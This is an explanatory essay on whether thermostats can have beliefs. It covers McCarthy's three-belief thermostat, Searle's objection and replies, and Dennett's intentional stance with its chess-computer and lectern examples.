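# Ascribing beliefs and goals to thermostats: McCarthy, Dennett and the intentional stance

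## Treating a thing as an agent in order to predict it

Someone who knows how thermostats work might still naturally say "The thermostat thinks the room is too cold" when a furnace starts up. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether such a sentence can be literally true. They use the word *ascription* for saying that a system has a certain belief, desire or goal. The thermostat became a standard test of when an ascription is true because it is about the simplest device that anyone is tempted to describe this way. Much of the vocabulary of the argument comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett.

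The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that even machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thought this remark damaging to anyone who hoped to get a theory of the mind out of artificial intelligence. He held that people are speaking metaphorically when they say that a door "knows" when to open or that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature, and that they find it natural to describe tools this way because tools serve their purposes. He asked the reader to consider what it would take for the "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, the sort that can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He admitted that he gave no argument that it has none. He held that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and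 that a theory that denies this refutes itself. He also worried that if thermostats have beliefs then perhaps telephones and livers do too, whereas a theory of mind was supposed to explain how minds differ from those things.

McCarthy (1980) replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* that he did not ascribe beliefs to all machines. He thought belief was worth ascribing to a system only when someone's knowledge about it is best expressed that way, and that thermostats are *sometimes* such systems. If you tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child can work out that the furnace will go off. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system if the only sets were empty or had one member, but a number system still has to include 0 and 1.

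Searle and McCarthy are partly addressing different questions. Searle asks what is in the thermostat, while McCarthy asks how ascribing beliefs to it helps the person who does so. Dennett's work is largely an attempt to show that a proper answer to the second question also answers the first.

### Beliefs, desires and prediction

In the standard sense, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case. The word here implies neither religious faith nor uncertainty, and most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. Philosophers call belief and desire *propositional attitudes*, meaning attitudes towards a state of affairs that a "that" clause describes. One farmer may hope that it will rain, another fear that it will, and a third simply believe it. What their attitudes are about is the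 same, and this is called their *content*. Belief and desire differ in what counts as a failure. Someone who believes that it is raining when it isn't has made a mistake, while someone who wants rain on a dry day has an unsatisfied desire but isn't mistaken.

Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that a person can want a two-ton diamond even if no such diamond has ever existed, whereas nobody can sit on a chair that doesn't exist. The words used to describe what someone wants or believes also matter. If I sit next to Jones, and Jones is the Mad Strangler, then I sit next to the Mad Strangler. But if I hope that Jones will marry my sister, it doesn't follow that I hope the Mad Strangler will. Anyone who ascribes a belief therefore has to word its content carefully, and with a thermostat it is far from obvious whether that content should be about the room or only about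 the air beside the sensor.

People ascribe beliefs and desires to one another mostly to explain what others have done and to predict what they will do next. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, the philosopher Paul Churchland (1981) argued that this practice amounts to a theory with rough laws, which he called folk psychology. One such law, which everyone uses though hardly anyone has stated it, is that if someone desires that *p*, believes that *q* would bring about *p*, and can bring about *q*, then, barring conflicting desires or a preferred strategy, that person will bring about *q*.

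We also use it on animals. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and a piece of cheese at another. We know the mouse will go towards the cheese, even if we have never studied mice in mazes, because we suppose that it sees both, wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat.

Earlier philosophers had found one difficulty with this practice close to fatal. No single piece of behaviour shows what someone believes without an assumption about what they want, or the other way round. If a man stands under a tree, we can infer that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry, and we can infer that he wants to stay dry only if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. If we ask him whether he believes that, his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett's solution was that, over the long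 run and in general, creatures have the beliefs and desires they *ought* to have in their circumstances, so an observer can start by attributing those.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett developed this idea with the example of a chess computer. If you are playing against one and want to predict its next move, you can use any of three methods, which he called stances.

The *physical stance* means predicting what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. For the chess computer, this would mean tracing the energy of your keystrokes through every component until the machine prints a reply. That would work in principle, but there are too many variables for anyone to do it. People resort to the physical stance mainly when something has gone wrong in one obvious place. For example, elementary physics is enough to predict that the computer will not make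 a move if it is unplugged or flooded.

Taking the *design stance* means predicting a system's behavior by assuming that it works as designed. If you have a computer's program, you can work out its reply by following the instructions on paper, without knowing anything about its circuits. You can take the design stance at several levels of detail, treating the machine as a set of strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. At each level you assume that every part works, and a broken part will make your prediction wrong.

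The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even the people who wrote them to predict from the design stance. They could still be predicted from the *intentional stance*, in which you treat a system as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants. You suppose that the computer has information about the position and the rules and that its goal is checkmate, then work out the best move and predict that it will make it. This requires a stronger assumption than the design stance does, that the design is good as well as intact, so a flaw in the program can make your prediction wrong even when every part is working. Dennett called such predictions precarious, and credited the programmers with the fact that they came true often enough to be worth making.

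A person can switch between the stances without contradiction, taking the intentional stance while playing against the computer, the design stance while improving its program, and the physical stance while repairing it. Prediction requires less knowledge but more assumptions as one moves from the physical stance to the design stance to the intentional stance.

The intentional stance also gives a coarser answer. Dennett (1981) noted in *True Believers* that it often fails to single out one chess move. A typical position offers many legal moves, perhaps half a dozen of which have some merit, and the stance narrows the prediction to those. Similarly, nobody can predict the exact trades a stockbroker will make today, but one can often be confident that he won't buy utilities.

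### Assigning beliefs and desires

*True Believers* sets out the procedure. First you decide to treat the object as a rational agent. Next you work out what beliefs it ought to have, and then what desires, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally you predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

The advice is to start by assuming that the agent is ideally rational, so that it believes whatever follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, and to relax this assumption as its performance gives you reason to. Prediction requires some assumption of this kind. Suppose you think a mouse believes that there is a cat on the left, and that it had better not go left if there is a cat there. You can't predict that it will avoid going left unless you also assume that it can combine these beliefs.

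Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to ascribe all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available. A person who has spent an hour in a room knows where the door is, but probably can't tell you the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, because they had no interest in counting. The rule ascribes a little too much, since people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs altogether. False beliefs need a separate explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool does so because he rightly believes that he is sitting in a bar, a yard from the stool, and that he seems to see a snake on it.

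To ascribe desires to an agent, you begin with survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Then you add whatever the agent believes to be good for it, and whatever it believes to be the best means to its other ends. Strange or self-destructive desires need an explanation of how the agent came to have them, as false beliefs do. Speech complicates this because people can declare desires far more specific than an observer could otherwise ascribe to them. Dennett's example is an order for a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. He suspected that having to put our wants into words often makes them look more specific than they were.

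The rule for ascribing beliefs refers to the agent's interests, and the rule for ascribing desires refers to its beliefs, so the reasoning is still circular, as it was for the man under the tree. In 1971 Dennett identified three things that limit which beliefs and desires an observer can ascribe: the creature's evident needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and the expectation that natural selection has designed it well. For a chess computer, the rules of the game and the designers' aims can provide similar limits. Without any such limits, the procedure gives an observer very little guidance.

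Dennett also acknowledged how little a successful prediction explains. You can confidently predict that if a thousand mathematicians are asked what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five. You would predict the same of Martian mathematicians, so a correct prediction doesn't show how a human brain does the calculation. A psychologist who describes some event in the brain as a "message" has, in Dennett's phrase, taken out a loan of intelligence, and must later explain how the brain uses the message without assuming a little reader inside the head.

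### From useful description to true believer

Dennett's claims for the method grew over ten years. In 1971 he defined an *intentional system* as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. This made the label relative to a predictor. The same chess computer counts as an intentional system for the opponent who reasons about its goals, but not for the repairman who traces its wiring. The definition does not imply that such systems really have beliefs. You will predict the same move whether you call what you ascribe to the computer beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots".

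*True Believers* is much bolder. An intentional system is now one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously" predictable from the intentional stance, and anything that meets this standard is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To believe that *p* is just to be an intentional system whose most predictive interpretation includes the belief that *p*, and there is no further fact about whether the system believes it. Dennett also withdrew the suggestion, which he admitted his earlier presentation had sometimes invited, that a thing might be a believer for one observer and not for another. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective matter.

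Dennett used astrology to illustrate his claim that whether something is an intentional system is a question of fact. If horoscopes did predict the lives of certain people, we could call those people astrological systems, and whether any existed would also be a question of fact. So far as we know, none do. But the comparison is open to an objection. If horoscopes worked on somebody, we would want to know why before agreeing that the stars ruled his life, and Dennett himself says that having a good strategy is different from knowing why it works. Searle raises this objection about robots. He grants that we would find it irresistible to ascribe a mind to a robot that behaved like a person, but only as a hypothesis about what was causing the behaviour, and he thinks we would drop that hypothesis on learning that a formal program was responsible.

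### Where other philosophers stand

The most direct opponents take beliefs to be inner states. Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to have a sentence in an inner "language of thought" that plays the right part in one's reasoning. On this view, behaviour is only evidence of belief, and whether a machine has beliefs depends on what goes on inside it.

*Interpretationism* is the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be best interpreted as having them. Its two best-known defenders are Dennett and Donald Davidson. Davidson imagined an observer trying to understand a being whose language was unknown to the observer. He counted the being as a believer if such an observer could in principle interpret its behaviour as rational speech. A thermostat would not meet this test because it does not speak.

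Others regard talk of beliefs as a useful fiction or instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the milder versions of this view to talk of the equator. No red stripe runs through the Congo, but saying that a country lies on the equator still says something true about where it is. Dennett's position is close to this view, and readers have long disagreed about whether he holds it.

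Churchland expected neuroscience to replace folk psychology and show that beliefs, like the celestial spheres, do not exist. If he is right, neither thermostats nor people have beliefs. He agreed that folk psychology is a predictive theory, but thought it a bad one because it sheds almost no light on sleep, memory, mental illness or learning. He also judged that we use it to explain one another hardly better than Sophocles did.

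Philosophers have not settled on any of these views. PhilPapers' *Grounds of intentionality* records 717 responses to a 2020 survey question that asked philosophers what makes a mental state be about something. About 15% favoured interpretation, and about 35% accepted or leaned towards an account in terms of causes or biological function.

These philosophers disagree about three questions that can be asked of particular cases, such as the thermostat. The first is whether successful prediction is enough to make it true that a thing wants something, or whether the thing must also have the right history or internal mechanism. The second is whether the answer depends on who is predicting, since the child with the candle gets some use out of the thermostat's "beliefs" and the engineer who built it doesn't need them. If a person wants things and a falling stone does not, the third question is whether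 there is a line somewhere between them or whether wanting comes in degrees, with the thermostat very near the bottom.

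## McCarthy's thermostat, with three beliefs and one goal

The remark that thermostats have beliefs comes from *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979), a paper mostly about computer programs. McCarthy wanted programs to be able to reason about what people and other machines know and want. A program that plans trips, for instance, has to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and to the airlines' reservation computers. Such a program needs rules for ascribing beliefs, and McCarthy tried his out on the thermostat because it is simple enough to show everything that goes into an ascription. He admitted that he also chose it to provoke people who thought crediting machines with beliefs was sloppy thinking.

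McCarthy distinguished between legitimate and useful ascriptions. An ascription is legitimate when it gives the same information about a machine as it would give about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. An ascription can be legitimate without being very useful. McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs was most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure we hardly know. He doubted that ascribing beliefs was ever logically required, even for people.

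### Beliefs for a program you can read in full

Ascribing beliefs to a program seems least useful when you have its complete listing. The listing determines what the program will do in any environment, and you could find out by simulating it, without using the word "belief". McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to such a program anyway.

Two of the reasons concern what people can find out in practice. Even if you have the program's listing, you usually can't see its state at a given moment, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what you do know about that state. Simulating the program may also be a billion times too slow, or you may not know the starting conditions, but you could still work out in your head what a program with certain beliefs would do.

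A third reason is that a statement about a program's beliefs may imply that it will do something whatever happens, which no finite number of simulations can show. McCarthy (1990) returned to this point in his notes on one of Dennett's books. He wanted to be able to say that he can't convince a certain person that 2 + 2 = 5 *no matter what* he says.

The other three reasons matter most to people who work on programs. A program's beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than its code. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, so a programmer can often diagnose a fault as a false belief and then read only enough code to find its cause. The difference between two programs may also be easiest to state as a difference in their beliefs.

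One of McCarthy's examples was a time-sharing system, a program that divides a computer's time among many users. If it doesn't run a user's program, perhaps it believes that he doesn't want it run, that it has just run, or that he has used up his quota. Someone who knows very little about the system's code can often test these guesses.

All six reasons come from limits on what people know and can compute, but McCarthy did not think this counted against them. The positions and velocities of all the molecules in a cup of coffee would describe it completely, but nobody looking at the cup could supply them. He called a way of describing things *epistemologically adequate* if it can express the information that someone can actually get in a given situation. He held that descriptions of machines need mental terms to be adequate in this sense. The usefulness of a mental description therefore depends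 on who is predicting, but its legitimacy may not, since McCarthy made legitimacy a separate condition.

### Belief predicates

McCarthy ascribed beliefs to a particular machine using a belief predicate, B(s,p), which means that the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. You choose the language of the sentences for convenience. The machine doesn't have to contain anything like them, so you can ascribe beliefs to dogs, corporations and thermostats without supposing that they know English.

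The predicate describes the machine's states, not directly its behaviour. McCarthy preferred this because a belief may never show in what someone does. For example, a person may think a colleague is thick-headed but be too polite to say so.

We can make up a predicate of this kind for a single machine, but McCarthy thought it was impossible to write a general formula that would list the beliefs of any machine in any surroundings. He instead proposed a *second-order definition*, which applies to belief predicates rather than to machines. He wrote it as β(W,M,B), which means that B is a good notion of belief for the machine M in the world W. "Good" means that B ascribes to the machine the beliefs we would expect it to have, whether or not those beliefs are true.

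McCarthy judged ascriptions as a whole set. To assess the claim that a machine believes the room is too cold, he would ask whether the complete rule that produces this ascription is a good one. Since several rules might pass, he suggested that a machine believes *p* in state *s* only if every reasonably good rule assigns it that belief in that state.

McCarthy also proposed a check on the second-order definition. Suppose someone builds a program that stores sentences in its memory, draws conclusions from them and acts on the conclusions. A predicate on which the program believes those sentences should satisfy the definition. He said it would be somewhat embarrassing if an entirely different set of beliefs did as well or better.

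### The thermostat at four temperatures

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The simplest belief predicate for the thermostat allows it only three beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. McCarthy also ascribed one goal to it, that the room should be OK. Searle later recalled asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and getting the same three beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints the passage.

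Suppose the setting is 20°C. The thermostat then believes that the room is too cold at 19°C or below, too hot at 21°C or above, and OK in between. Four readings taken one after another might go like this:

| Reading | Belief | Message to the furnace | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8°C | The room is too cold | "Too cold" | Comes on |
| 19.6°C | The room is OK | None | Stays on |
| 21.2°C | The room is too hot | "Too hot" | Goes off |
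| 20.3°C | The room is OK | None | Stays off |

The thermostat has the same belief at 19.6°C and 20.3°C, but the heater is on in one case and off in the other. McCarthy therefore said that the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on, or about the weather or the battle of Waterloo.

So you also can't tell what the heater is doing from the thermostat's current belief; you need to know the last message. McCarthy expected mental descriptions to have gaps of this kind. He thought that describing people in mental terms always leaves some of their behaviour unpredicted. By contrast, a programmer can ignore a computer's transistors because the values of the program's variables fully determine what the program will do.

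### Checking the three beliefs

McCarthy listed seven criteria for a good belief predicate but compared the thermostat with them only briefly. The thermostat does well on some, while others hardly apply to it.

A machine's beliefs should include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its other beliefs. A thermostat that believes the room is too cold should therefore also believe that it isn't too hot, but McCarthy's predicate doesn't ascribe this second belief to it. He noted that the thermostat does no reasoning. One could avoid this problem by limiting the language to the three sentences, since none of them follows from another.

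*Reasonable change.* New beliefs should follow from old ones or come from observation or from what the machine has been told, and the whole set shouldn't change too quickly. The thermostat's beliefs all come from observation and change only when the reading crosses 19°C or 21°C.

The thermostat's beliefs are consistent because it never has more than one of them at a time. McCarthy said they are consistent because they are independent, but that can't be quite right, since a room can't be both too hot and too cold.

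*Rational action.* If some of a machine's beliefs express goals, of the form "It would be good if ...", then the machine should do what it believes will achieve them. The more of its behaviour a predicate explains in this way, the better. At 18.8°C the thermostat has the goal that the room be OK, believes that the room is too cold, and sends a message that turns on the heat. To meet the criterion strictly, it should also believe that its message will warm the room, but McCarthy gave it no such belief. He made only the weaker claim that its beliefs lead to action "in accordance with the ascribed goal". Adding the missing belief would give the thermostat more than three.

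If a machine makes assertions, they should be among its beliefs, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. McCarthy first wrote that the thermostat tells the furnace that the room is too cold, which would be an assertion of something it believes. A little later he wrote that it communicates only commands, in which case there are no assertions to check.

A signal on a dedicated wire could be either, because it needs no wording. McCarthy's notes on Dennett describe a thermostat that shares a line with other devices, so each message has to include enough information to distinguish it from the rest. Its messages would need more grammar, even though its decisions would be as simple as before.

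Sometimes we want to ascribe introspective beliefs to a machine, meaning beliefs about its own beliefs or ignorance. The thermostat has none, since nothing it does gives us a reason to ascribe them. It doesn't believe that it believes the room is too hot, and McCarthy (1983) added in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* that it doesn't believe that it is a thermostat.

*Economy.* It is better to ascribe fewer beliefs, and beliefs that change less, as long as they account for the same behaviour. Suppose B₁(s,p) implies B₂(s,p) for every state s and sentence p, but not the other way round. If B₁ accounts for all the behaviour that B₂ accounts for, B₁ is better.

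McCarthy also considered a slightly more complex predicate, under which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. Its beliefs then differ between 19.6°C and 20.3°C, although it sends no message at either temperature. This extra distinction seems wasteful, but McCarthy wasn't sure which predicate was better. He would ascribe beliefs about the actual temperature if he wanted to consider errors in the thermometer.

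McCarthy also preferred predicates that apply to a family of machines over those that apply to only one, and this led to his best argument for ascribing beliefs to thermostats. He conceded that doing so has only "modest intellectual benefit" for a single simple thermostat. But across the class of possible thermostats, the beliefs are more constant than the mechanisms. The same three beliefs fit a thermostat that measures temperature with a metal strip that bends as it warms up and one that uses an electronic sensor.

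This is a good argument for preferring beliefs to a description of the mechanism. It is weaker against the best account that mentions no beliefs or goals, which we can call the *rival description*. On that account, the thermostat turns the heat on a degree below the setting and off a degree above. That is also true of every thermostat of this type, whatever is inside. Ascribing beliefs and a goal has an advantage only when we compare a wider range of devices. An air conditioner's control has a different switching rule, and a device that opened and closed windows would have another, but we could ascribe the same goal to all of them.

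### Faults, cars and stones

McCarthy naturally used mental terms when his own heating went wrong. His house had thermostats upstairs and downstairs that controlled the flow of hot water, and another that controlled the furnace to keep the water hot. One day, when it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold.

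Neither thermostat had made a mistake; a controller had tried to turn off the water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. McCarthy saw no reason to say the system *knew* it couldn't, since it had no way to report the failure or take it into account. The household coped by turning everything off until the house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. McCarthy remarked that the system was physically capable of doing this too, but didn't have the knowledge or the will.

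Someone who knows little about heating can use "mistakenly believed" and "tried but couldn't" to distinguish two kinds of fault. A plumber could call the same faults a "bad sensor" and a "stuck valve", so the mental terms probably help the householder more than the plumber.

In McCarthy's other case, someone has cut the wires between the thermostat and the furnace. He still wanted to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because this might help someone repair it. His "excuse", as he called it, was that we are entitled to think of the object as a broken temperature control system and not merely as a collection of parts.

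This concession is larger than it looks, because the thermostat no longer affects the room. If it still has a goal, that is because of what people made it for. Searle's explanation that people credit tools with mental states because tools extend their users' own purposes fits this case well.

McCarthy used cars to show that a machine's complexity doesn't determine whether we can usefully ascribe beliefs to it. Cars are more complex than thermostats, but he found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them, and he thought the same might be true of a computer's hardware without its program. A stone doesn't change or do anything that a belief could account for, so under the economy criterion the best predicate for it ascribes no beliefs.

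### Changing one belief and nothing else

If we say that the thermostat called for heat *because* it believed the room was too cold, we imply that it would not have called for heat if it had believed the room was OK. But its belief depends on the temperature of its sensor, which depends on the room. It isn't obvious what else we should imagine to be different when we imagine a different belief.

McCarthy dealt with this by defining some concepts *relative to an approximate theory*. He meant that a concept may have meaning only within a theory that leaves out most of the facts, and then can't be defined more precisely than the theory allows.

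He illustrated this with a theory that describes part of the world with three quantities, *x*, *y* and *z*. A fourth quantity, *u*, equals f(x,y,z), where f(1,1,1) = 3 and f(2,1,1) = 5. At present *x*, *y* and *z* are all 1, so *u* is 3. In the theory, if *x* were 2 then *u* would be 5, because we change *x* and leave *y* and *z* alone. But in the real world the three quantities may depend on one another, so someone might argue that if *x* were 2 then *y* would be 3, in which case *u* might not be 5. We should accept the statement about *u* as true of the world only if we have good reason to rely on the theory.

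McCarthy thought we often reason like this. One ski instructor says a pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. Another says the pupil fell because he didn't put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a film and agree that the first instructor was right. They can agree because they share a theory of skiing, and neither has to imagine a whole alternative world in which the pupil skied differently.

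We can treat the thermostat in the same way, using a theory that includes the room's temperature, the thermostat's setting, its belief and its goal. In this theory we can change the belief from "too cold" to "OK", keep everything else the same, and conclude that the thermostat would send no message.

In his reply to Searle, McCarthy made this kind of change physically, by holding a candle under the thermostat. If the room is at 18.8°C and the candle warms the sensor to 24°C, the thermostat falsely believes that the room is too hot and turns off the heat, although the room is hardly warmer than before.

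McCarthy hoped this approach would separate questions *within* a theory from the question of whether to accept it. People can often settle the first kind even when they disagree about the second. For example, anyone who accepts the three-belief theory will agree that the thermostat believes the room is too cold at 18.8°C, but Searle rejects the theory.

### Could a different set of beliefs fit as well?

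McCarthy thought that very different belief predicates would hardly ever be equally good for the same machine. If they were, an observer could choose what the machine believed. He explained why this would be rare by comparing ascription to code-breaking. A code-breaker guesses the kind of cipher and the meaning of parts of the text, and has solved it when the guesses turn the whole text into a plausible message. Nobody proves that the solution is unique, but people almost never find a second one unless the text is very short.

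Claude Shannon had worked out roughly how long a cryptogram must be before we should expect it to have only one solution. McCarthy (1989), in *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett*, gives Shannon's formula for this length, U = (log₂ K)/R, where K is the number of possible keys and R is the redundancy of the language in bits per letter. If a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, there are 26! possible keys, and log₂ K is about 88 bits. On a common estimate, English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, which makes U about 28 letters. McCarthy (1986), in a draft reply to Searle, put it at around 20.

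In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) posed two rare exceptions as puzzles. One was the French sentence "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" (the prisoner is dead, he said nothing). The letter *m* occurs in it only once, so a code-breaker could equally well read *mort*, dead, as *fort*, strong. McCarthy said that machines with more than one interpretation are similarly rare, and that their interpretations depend on some symmetry or differ only in a minor detail. He expected any reasonably elaborate robot to have just one interpretation.

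But a simple thermostat is more like a very short cryptogram. There are six ways to match the three sentences to its three states. If we require that it send no message when it believes the room is OK, two remain. One is McCarthy's. In the other, the thermostat believes the room is too hot whenever it is cold, and too cold whenever it is hot.

To rule out the second, we have to look beyond the thermostat. We need to know that it turns on a heater and not a cooler, or that its beliefs are supposed to come from observing the room. McCarthy's definition allows for this, because β(W,M,B) includes the world W as well as the machine. This means that the thermostat's mechanism alone doesn't determine what the thermostat believes.

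### McCarthy's differences with Dennett

McCarthy thought his reasons for ascribing mental qualities to machines were very similar to Dennett's. The main difference, as he saw it, was that Dennett had defended the general idea, while McCarthy was proposing criteria for ascribing particular qualities to particular machines.

McCarthy also thought Dennett had credited chess programs with too much, since almost all their beliefs were about particular positions. No program of the time could represent the fact that Black has a backward pawn, one its neighbours can't protect, and that White may be able to cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it. McCarthy blamed many of the programs' weaknesses on this lack of general beliefs. Similarly, he held that a program can use a rule of inference without believing it, because believing it requires a language that can express statements about sentences.

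McCarthy found the assumption of perfect rationality less useful than Dennett did. McCarthy (1981) noted that you can predict a chess program by ascribing ideas and goals to it even if they aren't good ones. For example, if you hear that it values rooks no more highly than knights, you can use that against it. McCarthy (1979) was not convinced that ascribing beliefs to something always requires ascribing goals to it, and he guessed that it would be reasonable to ascribe much less complete sets of mental qualities.

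McCarthy and Dennett disagreed most about prediction. Dennett held that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. McCarthy replied that scientists seek more than predictability. Someone could predict the paths of the planets perfectly and indefinitely without knowing that energy and momentum are conserved. He wanted ascriptions of belief to support general statements, as conservation laws do.

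### Searle's objection, premise by premise

Searle offered his objection as an assertion and not as an argument, but it has a clear structure:

1. A theory of the mind must be able to distinguish things that have minds from things that don't.
2. The difference must be in the things themselves. If it were only in the eye of the beholder, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.
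3. People have beliefs, and thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. The study of the mind starts from facts like these.
4. McCarthy's theory implies that thermostats have beliefs in exactly the same sense as people do.
5. The theory therefore denies one of the facts that it should have started from, so it is false.

McCarthy gave Searle some grounds for premise 4 by saying that a legitimate ascription gives the same information about a machine as about a person. But Searle also took him to mean that most of the other machines in the room have beliefs, including the tape recorder and the light switch. McCarthy had said only that most machines "capable of problem solving performance" have them.

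Searle illustrated premise 3 by listing features of real beliefs. He said they can be anxious or superstitious, for example, and that they have propositional content, direction of fit and conditions of satisfaction. Direction of fit means that a belief should match the world, whereas a desire need not. A belief's conditions of satisfaction are whatever would make it true.

The thermostat arguably meets the more technical items on this list, since its state ought to match the room's temperature and a candle can cause a mismatch, but it has no claim to be anxious or superstitious. McCarthy had already declined to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X", because he thought that machines have "rather varied little minds" and that we should ascribe each mental quality separately. If a belief must be capable of being anxious or dogmatic, then the thermostat has no beliefs, but Searle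 didn't explain why we should accept that condition.

### The replies

McCarthy's reply mainly addressed the idea that his theory would put minds everywhere. He ascribed beliefs only where doing so best expresses what someone knows, and he required the beliefs to satisfy axioms like those in his 1979 paper. His example was the child with the candle, who may never have heard of metal strips or switching temperatures but knows what it is to fool someone.

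McCarthy later found the same idea in the instructions for an electric blanket. They warned users not to put the control on a radiator, because it would "think" the entire room was hot and make the bed too cold. He thought the manufacturer could have left out the quotation marks, although he admitted that most people don't need the word "think" to understand how a thermostat works.

Searle can agree that this is useful without accepting that thermostats literally have beliefs, just as people can learn about electricity by thinking of water in pipes without concluding that wires contain water. McCarthy needed to show that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is more than a helpful comparison. He tried to do this by asking what words like "belief" mean when we apply them to people and animals.

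McCarthy argued that children learn to ascribe beliefs and desires because doing so explains behaviour, and that they can do this without knowing anything about neurons. His 1983 article uses the example "The dog wants to go out". This sentence is useful because it is connected with what the dog did, what it will do next and the state of its nervous system, though it isn't shorthand for any of these. It is also useful because it tells us something about the dog that corresponds to similar statements about people. If such sentences work this way, a very simple one might be true of a thermostat.

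Searle answered his critics by distinguishing intrinsic mental states from those we ascribe only relative to an observer. The German sentence "Es regnet" means that it is raining because people use it that way, but the sentence has no mental states. He thought that thermostats have beliefs only in this observer-relative sense, because we design them to serve our purposes, and that McCarthy had confused the two senses.

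Searle rejected the idea that we might discover premise 3 to be wrong, as physicists discovered that tables aren't as solid as they look. He said that we already know all the relevant facts about thermostats. To show that they have beliefs in the sense that he does, we would have to discover, for example, that by some miracle they have nervous systems. He added that even if a future science placed people and thermostats on a single continuum, people, but not thermostats, would still have beliefs in our present sense of the word.

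Dennett complained that Searle was relying on intuitions, and that one could produce opposite ones. Searle denied that he was merely reporting something he felt inclined to say. Dennett gives a fuller answer in a passage that McCarthy copied into his notes. He says that we first find that the intentional stance works on a thing, and credit it with beliefs. Only then do we try to interpret some of its internal states as representations, because of their role in regulating its behaviour. The London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* notes that he sometimes extended the stance even to a thermostat. On this view, a bent metal strip could represent a cold room because of what it does to the heating.

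Dennett also rejected Searle's contrast between intrinsic and borrowed meaning. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* he argued that our own mental states get their meaning from natural selection, much as a machine's states get theirs from its designers. McCarthy wrote to tell him that he had really understood the difference between their side and Searle's.

Donald Walter, of the Brain Research Institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, replied by parodying what Searle had said about another example. A metal strip doesn't keep the temperature within limits by itself, he wrote, and neither does a furnace, so should we refuse to believe that a system made of both can do it? The parody bears on the thermostat too, because the "hunk of metal on the wall" is only one part of a heating system. Perhaps the goal of keeping the room at 20°C belongs to the whole system. But that wouldn't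 show that the system has beliefs, because Searle can accept that it controls the temperature and deny that it needs beliefs to do so.

Searle, McCarthy and Dennett could agree about how the thermostat works and what it will do in any situation, so further experiments on it would not settle whether it has beliefs. Searle thinks having a belief requires inner causes of the right kind, such as those in a brain. McCarthy and Dennett think it requires a certain organisation, possibly a very simple one, that we can recognise from behaviour.

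McCarthy also has a problem that doesn't depend on Searle's premises. He denied that light switches have beliefs, but someone could say that a switch believes "Someone wants light" when it is up and "Nobody wants light" when it is down, and that its goal is to give people what they want. These beliefs would be consistent, come from outside, and lead to suitable action.

If we reject the switch's beliefs as uneconomical because "the circuit closes when the switch is up" explains everything it does, then "the circuit closes at 19°C and opens at 21°C" should count against the thermostat's beliefs too. McCarthy's criteria compare belief predicates only with each other, not with rival descriptions. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wrote *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, has a stricter test that excludes the thermostat, because a single mechanical rule covers everything it does.

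## The lectern that wants to stay put: goals fitted after the fact

Dennett had much the same trouble with a lectern as McCarthy had with the light switch. In the lecture that became *True Believers*, he asked his Oxford audience to suppose that the lectern in the room was fully rational, believed it was at the centre of the civilised world, and wanted above all else to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

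This is awkward for anyone who defines a believer as anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. We can do the same with any other object by seeing what it does and crediting it with a desire to do exactly that. We can say that a stone wants to lie in its field and that a river wants to reach the sea. These predictions all come true, so if successful prediction is enough to make something a believer, everything is a believer and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

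Dennett gave two reasons for disqualifying the lectern. The intentional stance gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing. We also tailored its beliefs and desires to fit what we knew, "in a quite unprincipled way". But he said the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and computers will do.

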